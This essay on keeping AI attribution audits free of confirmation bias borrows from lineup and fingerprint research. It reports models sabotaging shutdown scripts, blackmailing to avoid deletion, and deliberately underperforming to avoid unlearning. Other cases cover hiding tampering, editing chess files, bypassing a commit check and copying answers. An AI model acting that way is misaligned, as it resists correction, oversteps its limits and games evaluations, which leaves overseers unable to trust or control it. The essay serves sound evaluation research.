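# Designing attribution and interpretability audits that resist confirmation bias

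## What an audit attributes, and how confirmation bias gets in

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination of what the system does and, often, why. Companies and outside evaluators both audit models, and some laws now require an account of how a system works. Mahale (2026) points out in *Explanation Multiplicity* that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file a description of the system's general logic.

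Some audits measure only behaviour, such as how often a model refuses, cheats or gets things wrong. Others also make an attribution finding, which names a source or cause of the behaviour, such as a component inside the model, a set of training data or a motive. The remedy depends on the cause. If a coding agent disables a monitoring script because it misread the task, clearer instructions may be enough, but they probably won't be if it was trying to avoid the monitoring.

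An audit compares possible causes, called candidate explanations. The investigator usually suspects one of them already, the favoured explanation, and that suspicion can steer the inquiry towards it. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Police forces and crime laboratories have struggled with it for decades, and it has sometimes sent innocent people to prison. The safeguards that researchers devised for them are an obvious starting point for AI auditors.

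### Components, training data and motives

In a well-known example of tracing a behaviour to a component, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The natural continuation of "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom handed the keys to" is "Anna", and they traced this skill, called indirect object identification, to a circuit inside the model. Lin and Liu (2026) discuss this work at length in *Position*. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network's graph of neurons and connections that contains at least one path from input to output. Researchers look for a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own. A component can also be a labelled feature, which is a recurring pattern of internal activity that someone has given a name, such as "flattery".

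*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes a harmful behaviour to training data. The behaviour appeared in the open OLMo 2 models during the stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Goodfire ranked the training examples by their suspected responsibility for it. The company then removed the top 30,000, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, repeated that stage of training, and measured harmful responses to 120 new prompts. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so auditors often settle for an estimate. Influence functions, the subject of *Under the Influence* (2026), estimate how retraining a model without a given example would change its predictions.

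Motives are harder to pin down. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, to improve a funding email for a company based in Myanmar. One of the company's files showed that its main client used the product for mass surveillance. In 65% of runs, the model blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It could have done so out of ethical concern, legal caution, a wish to protect the investors, or obedience to an instruction it thought it saw in the files. Aditya and Gerson found that ethical concern was the largest of several drivers. This is an attribution finding about motive, which here can mean a consideration whose presence or absence changes what the model does. It need not imply anything about inner experience.

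### What the tools measure

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's internal activity. Researchers train it on labelled examples of honest and dishonest output, then test it on new cases. A good score shows that something correlated with the label can be read from the activity, but it does not show that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. A person or another model then names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The features in the dictionary depend partly on its size. Lin and Liu cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

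Interventions on activations go further, because the researcher changes the activity and watches the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, and activation patching copies activity from one run of the model into another. These methods come closest to a causal test, but the results can depend heavily on how the activity is changed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons to zero with filling them with values from other inputs, and the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons.

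An auditor can also change the prompt or the environment instead of the model's internals. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance material with mundane content, whistleblowing fell from 65% to zero. But it is hard to know what else the edit changed.

The last item is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating suspicious model behaviour, treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses but not always faithful to the real cause, so the paper follows up on those hypotheses by changing the environment.

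Each of these tools rests on assumptions that a good score cannot confirm. Lin and Liu write that "validation is not identification", meaning that a component can pass its test and still be only a correlate of the cause. Of ten interpretability papers they picked by hand, none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims, and five offered a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it does show that careful readers of such papers often have to work out the assumptions themselves. A favoured explanation can easily go unchallenged when the assumptions behind it are unstated.

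### Three routes for confirmation bias

*The forensic confirmation bias* (Kassin, Dror and Kukucka, 2013) describes confirmation bias as a tendency to seek, perceive, interpret and even create evidence in ways that support existing beliefs. In an audit, it can affect which tests auditors choose, how they read the results and when they stop.

The classic demonstration of the first route is a number puzzle. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and told them whether each one fitted. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six students gave the correct rule at their first attempt. Twenty-two began with a wrong rule, nearly always too narrow, such as "increasing in intervals of two", and one never announced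 a rule.

A student who suspects the rule is "increasing by two" and tries 6, 8, 10 gets a yes. Any other triple that increases by two, such as 20, 22, 24, would also get a yes, because the real rule is that the numbers increase. Only a triple that breaks the suspected rule but fits the real one, such as 2, 4, 7, can expose the mistake. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, named the students' habit the positive test strategy, which means checking cases where one's idea predicts that the property will be present.

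They also defended the strategy. If the real rule had been "three even numbers", the positive test 1, 3, 5 would have received a "no" and refuted the guess immediately. When a guess is too broad, only positive tests can refute it. The strategy fails when everything that fits the guess also fits the real rule, as Wason had arranged, and an investigator can't tell in advance whether that is the case.

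An auditor can easily end up in that situation. Suppose the agent that disabled a monitoring script disables anything that slows its work. An auditor who suspects evasion sets up five more monitoring scripts, the agent disables all five, and the case looks strong. The useful test is a script that slows the agent just as much but monitors nothing. Klayman and Ha describe a variation on the puzzle in which Tweney and colleagues told participants that each triple was either "DAX" or "MED", instead of right or wrong. Participants tried even fewer triples that they expected to fall outside their DAX rule, yet they did much better, because they treated MED as a second rule and ran positive tests on that too. This suggests that auditors who name a rival explanation are more likely to test it.

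A test can also make an idea look better supported than it is even when nobody is biased. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers to spot deception from numerical representations of a model's text. The classifiers caught 89% of deceptive cases when the test mixed output from different models, but only 2% when honest and deceptive text came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model was writing. An auditor satisfied with 89% would have had little reason to run the second test.

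The second way confirmation bias gets in is through the reading of ambiguous results. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, several FBI examiners matched a fingerprint from a bag of detonators to Brandon Mayfield, an American Muslim lawyer in Oregon, and an examiner working for his defence agreed. Spanish authorities then matched the print to someone else. Kassin and colleagues note that the examiners had compared the print with Mayfield's before properly analysing it on its own, and that they knew facts about the case that the comparison did not need and that made them suspicious of him. An internal FBI investigation and a report by the Office of the Inspector General both listed confirmation bias as a contributing factor.

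Confirmation bias can arise in far less serious circumstances than a terrorist attack. In a 2009 experiment by O'Brien, described by Kassin and colleagues, participants read a mock police file with weak evidence against one man. Those who had to name a likely offender early then searched for and interpreted further evidence in line with their choice. Writing down the favoured explanation at the start of an audit is good record-keeping, but it may also make auditors more committed to that explanation.

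Chains of thought are ambiguous in this way. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once when it justified its actions, and the motive with the largest measured effect was not the one it cited most often. A reader who expected to find legal caution would have found many mentions of it.

Stopping early is the third way confirmation bias gets in. Wason's students whose first announced rule was wrong had tried 3.68 triples on average, compared with 8.0 for those whose first rule was right. Of the 22 who were wrong, 18 announced a rule that included the reason they had given for their first triple. The comparison is imperfect because Wason had asked everyone to use as few triples as possible, though he had also told them to announce a rule only when highly confident. Similarly, an auditor who believes violent stories caused a model's behaviour, ranks the training data by influence and sees violent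 stories near the top may well stop there. *Under the Influence* warns that a high score can come from some other feature that those examples share with the behaviour, and the ranking alone would not show this.

### Fraud, noise and explanations that tie

Kassin and colleagues stress that confirmation bias requires neither self-interest nor conscious awareness. Fraud is deliberate, but the two can look identical from outside. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports a desired claim, despite negative results from the others. An honest analyst can do much the same by concluding that the methods with unwelcome results were set up wrongly. Requiring analysts to report every method they tried helps guard against this mistake and at least makes deliberate selection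 riskier.

Random error has no preferred direction. Fingerprint examiners who see the same evidence twice reach a different conclusion about 10% of the time, according to research that Kassin and colleagues cite. Averaging repeated judgements reduces this kind of error, but not a bias that all the judgements share. In the Mayfield case, several examiners agreed on the same wrong identification.

Sometimes the evidence fits several explanations equally well, and even an unbiased auditor cannot tell which is right. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. In one network, which computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true, they found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and two different algorithms that both matched the network's internal workings without error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports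 that in ordinary language models, alternative sets of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

Mahale tested how the choice of settings affects an audit statement by running circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, for the same indirect-object task, under 15,840 combinations of settings, each setting taken from published software. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a statement about how the model does the task, and two such statements picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed about location. The study covered only one small model and one task, and the circuits were still more consistent than random ones of the same size. No analyst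 with a preference took part, so none of the disagreement is confirmation bias. But an analyst who preferred the early-layer answer could find published settings that produce it, and might never learn that other settings produce the opposite answer.

### The lineup as an experiment

Eyewitness researchers faced a version of this problem in police lineups, where a witness views a suspect among fillers, people the police know to be innocent of the crime, and says whether the culprit is there. In *Eyewitness Identification Procedures*, Wells, Small and colleagues (1998) examined the first 40 convictions in the United States that DNA evidence overturned. In 36 of them, at least one witness had wrongly identified the convicted person.

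Their recommendations rely on an analogy between a police lineup and an experiment, which Wells proposed in 1988 and worked out formally with Luus in 1990. The police hypothesize that the suspect is the culprit. They gather materials (photographs of the suspect and the fillers), choose a design (who stands where), instruct a subject, run the procedure, record the data and reconsider the hypothesis. An audit that compares explanations has the same parts.

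| Police lineup | Experiment | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Hypothesis under test | Favoured explanation |
| Fillers | Control materials | Explanations that the auditor knows to be wrong |
| Witness | Subject | Person or model that judges the evidence |
| Administrator | Experimenter | Person or script that presents the evidence |
| Identification, or "not there" | Data | Explanation chosen, or "none of these" |

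Comparing a police lineup to a laboratory experiment makes mistakes in the lineup easier to see. APS's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, a report on Wells's 2017 address to the Association for Psychological Science, gives the example of a researcher who tells participants the hypothesis halfway through an experiment. Wells and colleagues list other mistakes, including asking the witness about the suspect but not about the fillers, and treating an identification as significant while ignoring a failure to identify anyone. The corresponding mistakes in an audit are mentioning the suspected motive in a judge model's prompt, running extra experiments only on the favoured circuit, and leaving a null result out of the report. Wells and colleagues took their recommendation of double-blind testing, in which neither the administrator nor the witness knows which person is the suspect, directly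 from experimental practice.

The table's comparison of the judge in an audit to an eyewitness is loose. A witness has a memory of the crime that the police lack, whereas the judge has only the evidence presented and, in many audits, is the same person who formed the suspicion. The judge is more like a fingerprint examiner, so forensic science matters here as much as eyewitness research.

The lineup comparison breaks down more seriously because a model's behaviour can have several true causes at once, while a standard lineup has one suspect, who did it or didn't. In the funding-email case, removing the ethical content cut whistleblowing from 65% to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when Aditya and Gerson removed several factors together. Stronger causes also hid some of the others. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate once other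 motives were gone. An auditor who picks one explanation from a list and rules out the rest would be wrong here even if that explanation was correct. A filler explanation therefore has to be false, not just weaker than another one.

Unlike a suspect in a lineup, an explanation can also be partly right. "Increasing by two" is the wrong account of Wason's rule, yet every triple that increases by two fits the rule. A circuit may account for only most of a behaviour, and a feature's label may be too broad or too narrow. An audit therefore needs a way to record that an explanation is partly right.

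In staged-crime experiments, researchers can tell who was right because they know the culprit, and in real cases DNA sometimes settles the question later. For motives in ordinary models, *Model Incrimination* concedes that no such ground truth is available and relies instead on agreement between independent experiments. That is reasonable as long as the experiments don't share an assumption or an investigator's expectations.

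An audit has the advantage of being easy to repeat. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that police may have only one or two witnesses and cannot get more, and a witness's memory and confidence change with questioning. An auditor who has kept the original files can run the same model thousands of times from the same starting point, alter one detail, and measure rates with little random error. But this also makes it easy to keep running tests until one agrees with the favoured explanation, as the spread of Mahale's results suggests. The auditor also remembers the earlier runs and what they seemed to show, even after the model is reset.

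## How the list of explanations limits what an audit can find

By running a model thousands of times, an auditor can measure precisely how often it misbehaves, but can't learn why unless the true cause is among the explanations they compare. Investigators who start from different lists of explanations can read the same transcripts and reach opposite conclusions, as has happened repeatedly in research on whether models scheme, cheat or resist being switched off.

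### Strong against one rival, weak against another

In the example of the coding agent that disabled a monitoring script, an auditor who suspects sabotage estimates that a saboteur would disable the script with probability 0.8. The auditor puts the probability at 0.05 for an agent making a random error, since such an error would seldom hit that particular script. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.05 = 16, so the result is 16 times as probable under sabotage as under random error.

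A colleague then notices that the instructions told the agent to stop anything that slowed its work. An agent that took this too literally would disable the script with probability 0.7. The ratio for sabotage against this explanation is 0.8 divided by 0.7, or about 1.14, which is hardly evidence for sabotage.

The probability of an explanation after seeing the result is its starting probability times the probability of the result if that explanation is true, divided by the sum of these products for the whole list. If all the explanations start out equally probable, the starting probabilities cancel. The probability of sabotage is then 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%, on the two-item list and 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05 + 0.7), or 52%, on the longer list.

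| Explanation | Probability of the result | Conclusion from two explanations | Conclusion from three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 0.80 | 94% | 52% |
| Random error | 0.05 | 6% | 3% |
| Misread instruction | 0.70 | not listed | 45% |

The 94% was correct only if sabotage and random error were the only possible explanations. Repeating the test does little to fix this. If the agent disables the script in ten out of ten independent runs, the likelihood ratio of sabotage to random error grows to about a trillion, but the ratio of sabotage to a misread instruction reaches only 3.8. Even the 3.8 depends on the auditor knowing that the probability of disabling the script is 0.8 under sabotage and 0.7 under a misreading, and nobody can predict a model's behaviour that precisely. If both probabilities are actually 0.75, the ratio stays at 1 however many runs the auditor adds.

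A better test would be one for which the explanations predict different results. For example, the auditor could rewrite the instructions to protect the monitoring script explicitly. A saboteur might still disable the script with probability 0.7, but an agent that had misread the old instructions, or one making random errors, would do so with probability 0.05. With all three explanations on the list, the probability of sabotage rises back to 94% if the agent disables the script again. If the agent leaves it alone, the probability of sabotage falls to 25% and that of misreading rises to 70%. An auditor who had considered only the first two explanations would have had no reason to run this test.

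An auditor can add "something else" to the list to acknowledge that it may be incomplete, but an unspecified cause predicts nothing in particular, so it has no likelihood to include in the calculation. The auditor has to judge how much probability to reserve for it, which people do badly.

### What people do when an option is missing

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a branching diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, and vandalism, plus a seventh for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems".

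Two more groups saw diagrams with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other problems", so the share given to that branch should have risen to 46.8% in one group and 61.1% in the other, but it rose only to 14.0% and 22.7%. Most of the missing probability went to the causes that were still listed. In the first group, the battery's share went from 26% to 43%. Experienced mechanics did only somewhat better, giving "all other problems" 21.5% when their colleagues' answers to the full diagram implied 44.1%.

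Some of this may be sensible trust, since people could reasonably assume that whoever drew the diagram had included the main causes. But readers of an audit report are in the same position. If the report compares only sabotage and random error, most readers will assume that the auditor considered and dismissed the other serious possibilities.

O'Brien's 2009 experiments with a mock police file suggest that lengthening the list of explanations isn't enough to counter confirmation bias. Naming a suspect early biased participants. Asking them why their suspect might be the wrong one reduced the bias, but asking them to list further suspects did not.

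This seems to conflict with the number puzzle in which people did much better once they had a second rule, "MED", to think about. The difference may be that participants in the puzzle tested the second rule, whereas people can list another suspect without investigating him. If so, an auditor should write down what each candidate explanation predicts and which result would count against it, and then run the test. Nobody seems to have tried this comparison with AI auditors.

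Sometimes the true cause is one that few people would think to list. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a maths evaluation along with a note, supposedly from an earlier instance of R1. In the note, the earlier instance claimed to have made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked during the evaluation whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, concealment fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. Aditya and Gerson tentatively concluded that R1 was mostly being consistent with what it took to be its own earlier decision, rather than acting on the more obvious motive, an objection to autonomous weapons. They got the idea from reading its chains of thought.

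### Borrowed suspicions

Auditors also pick up explanations from their tools. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigated models with planted hidden behaviours. In some runs the agent could read summaries of earlier conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditing tool. Those conversations used Petri's standard scenarios, most of which give a model the chance to commit high-stakes sabotage.

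Agents that read the summaries probed the model about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these runs used their probes on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Self-preservation was not among the 14 planted behaviours. The agent's working budget covered only text that the agent itself wrote, so the summaries did not use it up directly, and a lack of room probably doesn't explain the drop in probing.

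The summaries did help with some behaviours. One planted behaviour was deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them. But for a planted concern with animal welfare, the count fell from 60 without the summaries to 37 with them. This is roughly what one would expect if the scenarios directed the agent's attention to whatever their designers had in mind. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and stronger models may be less easily led.

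Even with good evidence, the agents did not always find the right explanation. One model had a planted habit of becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement. Sheshadri and colleagues remark that checking whether evidence supports an idea is easy compared with coming up with the right idea.

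### The shutdown experiments

A well-known dispute about models that avoid being switched off also centred on self-preservation. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script and carried on with the problems.

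*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives figures from the full study of thirteen models by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up Palisade's first report. They rebuilt the experiment for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied the instructions, and ran each version 1,000 times.

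| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Original set-up, no advance notice of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediately running the command as non-compliance, and in many runs Gemini only tried to save its results or submit its answers early. They also ran the last three versions on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and both complied in all 500 runs.

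At least three explanations were possible: the model might have a drive to survive, it might be determined to finish its task, or it might not know which of two conflicting instructions to follow. The third row of the table fits the last explanation well, but it also fits a survival drive that yields to a clear order, so it can't distinguish between the two. The final row is more useful because a model that has finished its task still has its survival to protect. If a survival drive caused resistance in even 1% of such runs, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs in a row would be about 1 in 23,000.

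That calculation applies only if the model took the threat seriously. In the original version, Gemini wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. In the version with advance notice, it failed to comply less often, but wondered this in 89% of those runs. Google DeepMind accepts that models may have understood that the test was contrived. The concern extends well beyond this experiment. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

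A reader of the DeepMind post proposed an explanation that its analysis had left out. Staying switched on is useful for almost any goal (an idea called instrumental convergence), and the model may recognise this and act on it until an explicit instruction outweighs it. On this view, the instructions weren't especially ambiguous, and clearer ones only hid reasoning that will become stronger in more capable models. One of the post's authors replied that the results were consistent with the model reasoning this way about the task at hand. But the author considered a general tendency towards self-preservation, learned in training, to be a further claim, and no longer regarded the experiment as evidence for it.

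Grok 4's resistance to shutdown is the hardest to explain by ambiguous instructions. According to Thorstad, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task only lowered the rate to 67%. It fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Better wording might have helped sooner, since Google DeepMind found its own prompts more effective than Palisade's clarified ones, but it did not test Grok 4. Confusion about instructions is therefore a well-supported explanation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, but still a guess for Grok 4, which resisted most often. Thorstad concludes instead from the same numbers that a problem largely confined to one model in thirteen is poor evidence of widespread resistance.

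A member of the Palisade team has since replied that the team never attributed the behaviour to a survival drive, and that both groups agree it came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, still present the Palisade work as a study of self-preservation that lacked the controls to rule out simpler explanations. If the reply is right, Rajamanoharan and Nanda refuted an explanation that readers had brought to the study. A clear list of candidate explanations in the first report, including the task-completion drive, might have prevented much of the argument.

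The agreed explanation still leaves some cause for concern. Google DeepMind describes the results as evidence of accident risk, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. A developer can reduce that risk with clearer instructions and permissions, but these would do little to stop a model determined to survive.

### Other alarming behaviour with duller causes

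*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on investigating why models take bad actions, lists the shutdown experiments among ten cases in which researchers looked into alarming behaviour and found a more innocent explanation.

In one test, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.5 search results containing fake defamatory material about the company, and the model made up different results, which looked like deception on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic investigated and found that Claude had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to hijack a model. Claude had learned in training to ignore such text. An auditor who considered only "honest mistake" and "loyalty to Anthropic" would have missed the correct explanation.

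In another case, models blackmailed a person who was about to delete them. The prompt had told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Separately, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the rate. The instruction evidently had a large effect, but it doesn't explain the remaining 18%.

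The innocent explanation is less convincing in a third case. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, was asked to improve another model's general ability at maths, but often copied in the answers to the practice problems instead. It stopped when it had to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The post takes this as a sign of poor judgement rather than cheating. But a model that cheats when it expects nobody to notice would probably also stop if it were asked about it every turn. Both explanations predict the result, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1.

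The post presents ten cases chosen to show that a bad action doesn't prove a bad motive. They do show this, but they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour turns out to be innocent, because nobody has compiled a comparable list of cases where it wasn't.

### The dispute over "scheming" research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't share, has neglected mundane explanations. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

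The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers took such moments as evidence of language but did not work out how often similar combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same result with his own chimpanzee Nim, recorded every session and reviewed the tapes. He found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. He also proposed an explanation others had left out, that the animals produced signs more or less at random until food or tickling arrived. This explanation fitted Nim's longest "sentence", sixteen signs that repeatedly demanded an orange.

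Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in scheming research: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that attributes beliefs and desires to models too freely. The missing control conditions are the most relevant to the list of explanations. They write that many studies in effect compare a model's behaviour with perfect behaviour, which any model will fall short of through randomness alone.

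One of their examples is a study of models that cheat at chess by altering the game's files. They accept the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might equally have been playing badly. In another study, researchers instructed models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, found that they did so, and warned that models could hide their abilities from evaluators. The result fits the ordinary explanation that models follow instructions.

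Summerfield and colleagues also suggest keeping the structure of a test but replacing its menacing story with a harmless one, a control that auditors could easily adopt. A model told both to finish its problems and to shut itself down has conflicting instructions, as does a model told to recommend one dessert while learning that another is better. If the model wavers equally in both cases, its wavering over shutdown needs no special explanation.

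A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies accepted much of this in a public reply. The researcher agreed that measuring how likely a model is to misbehave requires controls, because a prompt can produce almost any rate, but made an exception for red-teaming, where testers search for any failure they can provoke. A single case of blackmail disproves the claim that a model never blackmails, with or without a control group. The researcher also objected to the criticism of the blackmail study, which had stated prominently that it was a stress test and not a picture of normal use.

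The sharpest disagreement was over whether to describe models using words for beliefs and desires. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to commit crimes on stage reveals little about the person. The reply was that if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, those words are the right ones for describing the character, which is what users deal with.

The exception for red-teaming seems right to me in one respect only: it covers the claim that something happened.

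A report that explains why a behaviour occurred makes an attribution finding and needs to consider rival explanations. Gupta and colleagues propose much the same distinction, requiring stronger evidence for claims about causes than for claims about behaviour.

### When the investigator prefers an innocent explanation

Summerfield and colleagues warn that people worried about AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. The opposite bias is just as possible. An investigator who expects the model to be confused, or whose employer wants to release it, can keep editing the prompt until the bad behaviour disappears and then declare that the model had misunderstood.

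A dispute over sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, shows how hard it can be to tell a fair test from a search for excuses. Aditya and Gerson gave models a maths test and told them, in a documentation file, that a model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning", which removes knowledge, instead of being deployed. R1 and o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. They could have been trying to get deployed or keep their abilities, but R1's chains of thought often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score.

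Aditya and Gerson made two sets of changes to clear up the confusion without forbidding underperformance. In the first, they deleted a line about seeing whether the model could be deployed, made the file longer, and marked the section on consequences as for developers only. In the second, they moved that section into a log of past edits, with an explanation that the policy still applied but the model was not supposed to see it. Underperformance largely vanished in both models, and Aditya and Gerson concluded that confusion explained nearly all of it.

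When Aditya and Gerson only told R1 that the goal was to measure its maximum ability, it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs, compared with 6.3% under the more thorough changes. In one chain of thought, R1 acknowledged the goal, then wrote that "we must avoid being too good at arithmetic to be deployed". Aditya and Gerson took this to mean that R1 gave the file priority over the clarification, but the sentence could just as well come from a model that was trying to get deployed.

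In an online discussion, a researcher from an earlier and more extensive study of o3 objected to the conclusion. In that study, o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when the stated consequence was something else. A model merely confused by the file should have underperformed in both situations. Defenders of the confusion explanation answered that the prompt had mentioned deployment, so only a consequence about deployment would contradict it and confuse the model. They asked for the same comparison without the prompt's mention of deployment.

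The objector had data from 200 runs per condition. Across seven versions of the prompt, o3 showed no statistically significant underperformance when a high score led to a spreadsheet update, a loss of points, or an increase or decrease in European regulation. In many versions that did not mention deployment, it still underperformed significantly when a high score had the original kind of consequence. The defenders accepted that this answered their objection and regretted writing that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour.

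Confusion therefore doesn't fully explain o3's underperformance. The objector claimed only that some of it came from a wish to avoid the consequences, and the data don't show how much. The evidence of confusion is stronger for R1, because researchers could read its full chain of thought, but the defenders agreed that they should run the comparison of consequences on R1 too.

The two sides still disagreed about what it means when an edited prompt removes the behaviour. The objector expected some combination of edits to remove almost any misbehaviour, even in a model trained to underperform. The defenders replied that they had designed their edits to address confusion, developed them on R1, and applied them to o3 unchanged, rather than searching for a combination that worked.

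How strongly a successful edit supports an explanation depends on how many edits the auditor tried. Suppose that a given edit stops the behaviour in 90% of cases where the model is confused and 20% of cases where it is sabotaging. If the auditor chooses one edit in advance and it works, the likelihood ratio in favour of confusion is 4.5. Suppose instead that the auditor tries ten independent edits and reports the first that works. At least one will almost certainly succeed if the model is confused, but the chance is also 89% if it is sabotaging, so the ratio falls to 1.12. A reader who sees only the successful edit can't tell whether the auditor chose it in advance or found it after several attempts, so the report should state how many edits the auditor tried and what happened with each.

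Investigators looking for misbehaviour can also make a result easier to get, by trying ten scenarios and reporting only the one that produced blackmail. A Palisade team member raised this point about the shutdown experiments, saying the team had found the behaviour on roughly its second attempt but outsiders had no way of knowing this.

An innocent explanation also needs a prediction that could prove it wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a software library, but a checking tool blocked the commit because the library already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, against its instructions, instead of fixing the errors. One innocent explanation is that Kimi believed it wasn't supposed to fix them. If so, it should sometimes have recommended bypassing the check when the investigators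 described the situation and asked what to do, but it never did. Workarounds also became less common as the investigators reduced the number of errors, as one would expect if Kimi was avoiding work. The post therefore attributes the workarounds to laziness, and notes that a further test found no sign of Kimi trying to hide them.

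## Choosing fillers, and what they did in lineups and fingerprint comparison

Adding a serious rival to the list of explanations gives an audit a better chance of finding the true cause, but it doesn't show whether the people judging the evidence are reading it carefully or just picking the explanation they expected. Police lineups deal with this problem by including fillers, people known to be innocent, and an audit can likewise include explanations the auditor already knows to be false.

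### What a filler does

If the police show a witness a single photograph of an innocent man and ask whether he is the robber, a witness who is guessing may well say yes, and nobody can tell from the answer that it was a guess. If the police instead put the photograph among five fillers, a guess has only a one-in-six chance of landing on the suspect. The other guesses land on fillers, who are in no danger of arrest, and the police know at once that the witness is wrong.

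Fillers reduce the risk that a witness will pick an innocent suspect, but they don't remove it. In their 1998 recommendations, Wells and colleagues cited an estimate that about 60% of real witnesses pick someone even when the culprit isn't in the lineup. If the lineup is fair and has six people, a sixth of those picks land on the innocent suspect, which is 10% of all witnesses. With ten people the figure would be 6%, and with twenty, 3%. Each extra filler helps less than the one before, and any cut-off would be arbitrary, so they recommended no particular number.

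In an audit, only fillers can expose a judge who is guessing. Picking a serious rival to the favoured explanation isn't a visible mistake, because the rival may be right. If three of six explanations are fillers, a judge who picks at random has a 97% chance of choosing at least one filler over five cases. With one filler in six, the chance is 60%.

### The lineup recommendations of 1998 and 2020

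Under the 1998 rule on fillers, the suspect should not stand out from the fillers, either because of the witness's description of the culprit or for any other reason. Suspects have stood out because they were the only person who fitted the description, the only one dressed like the culprit, or the only one photographed from a different angle.

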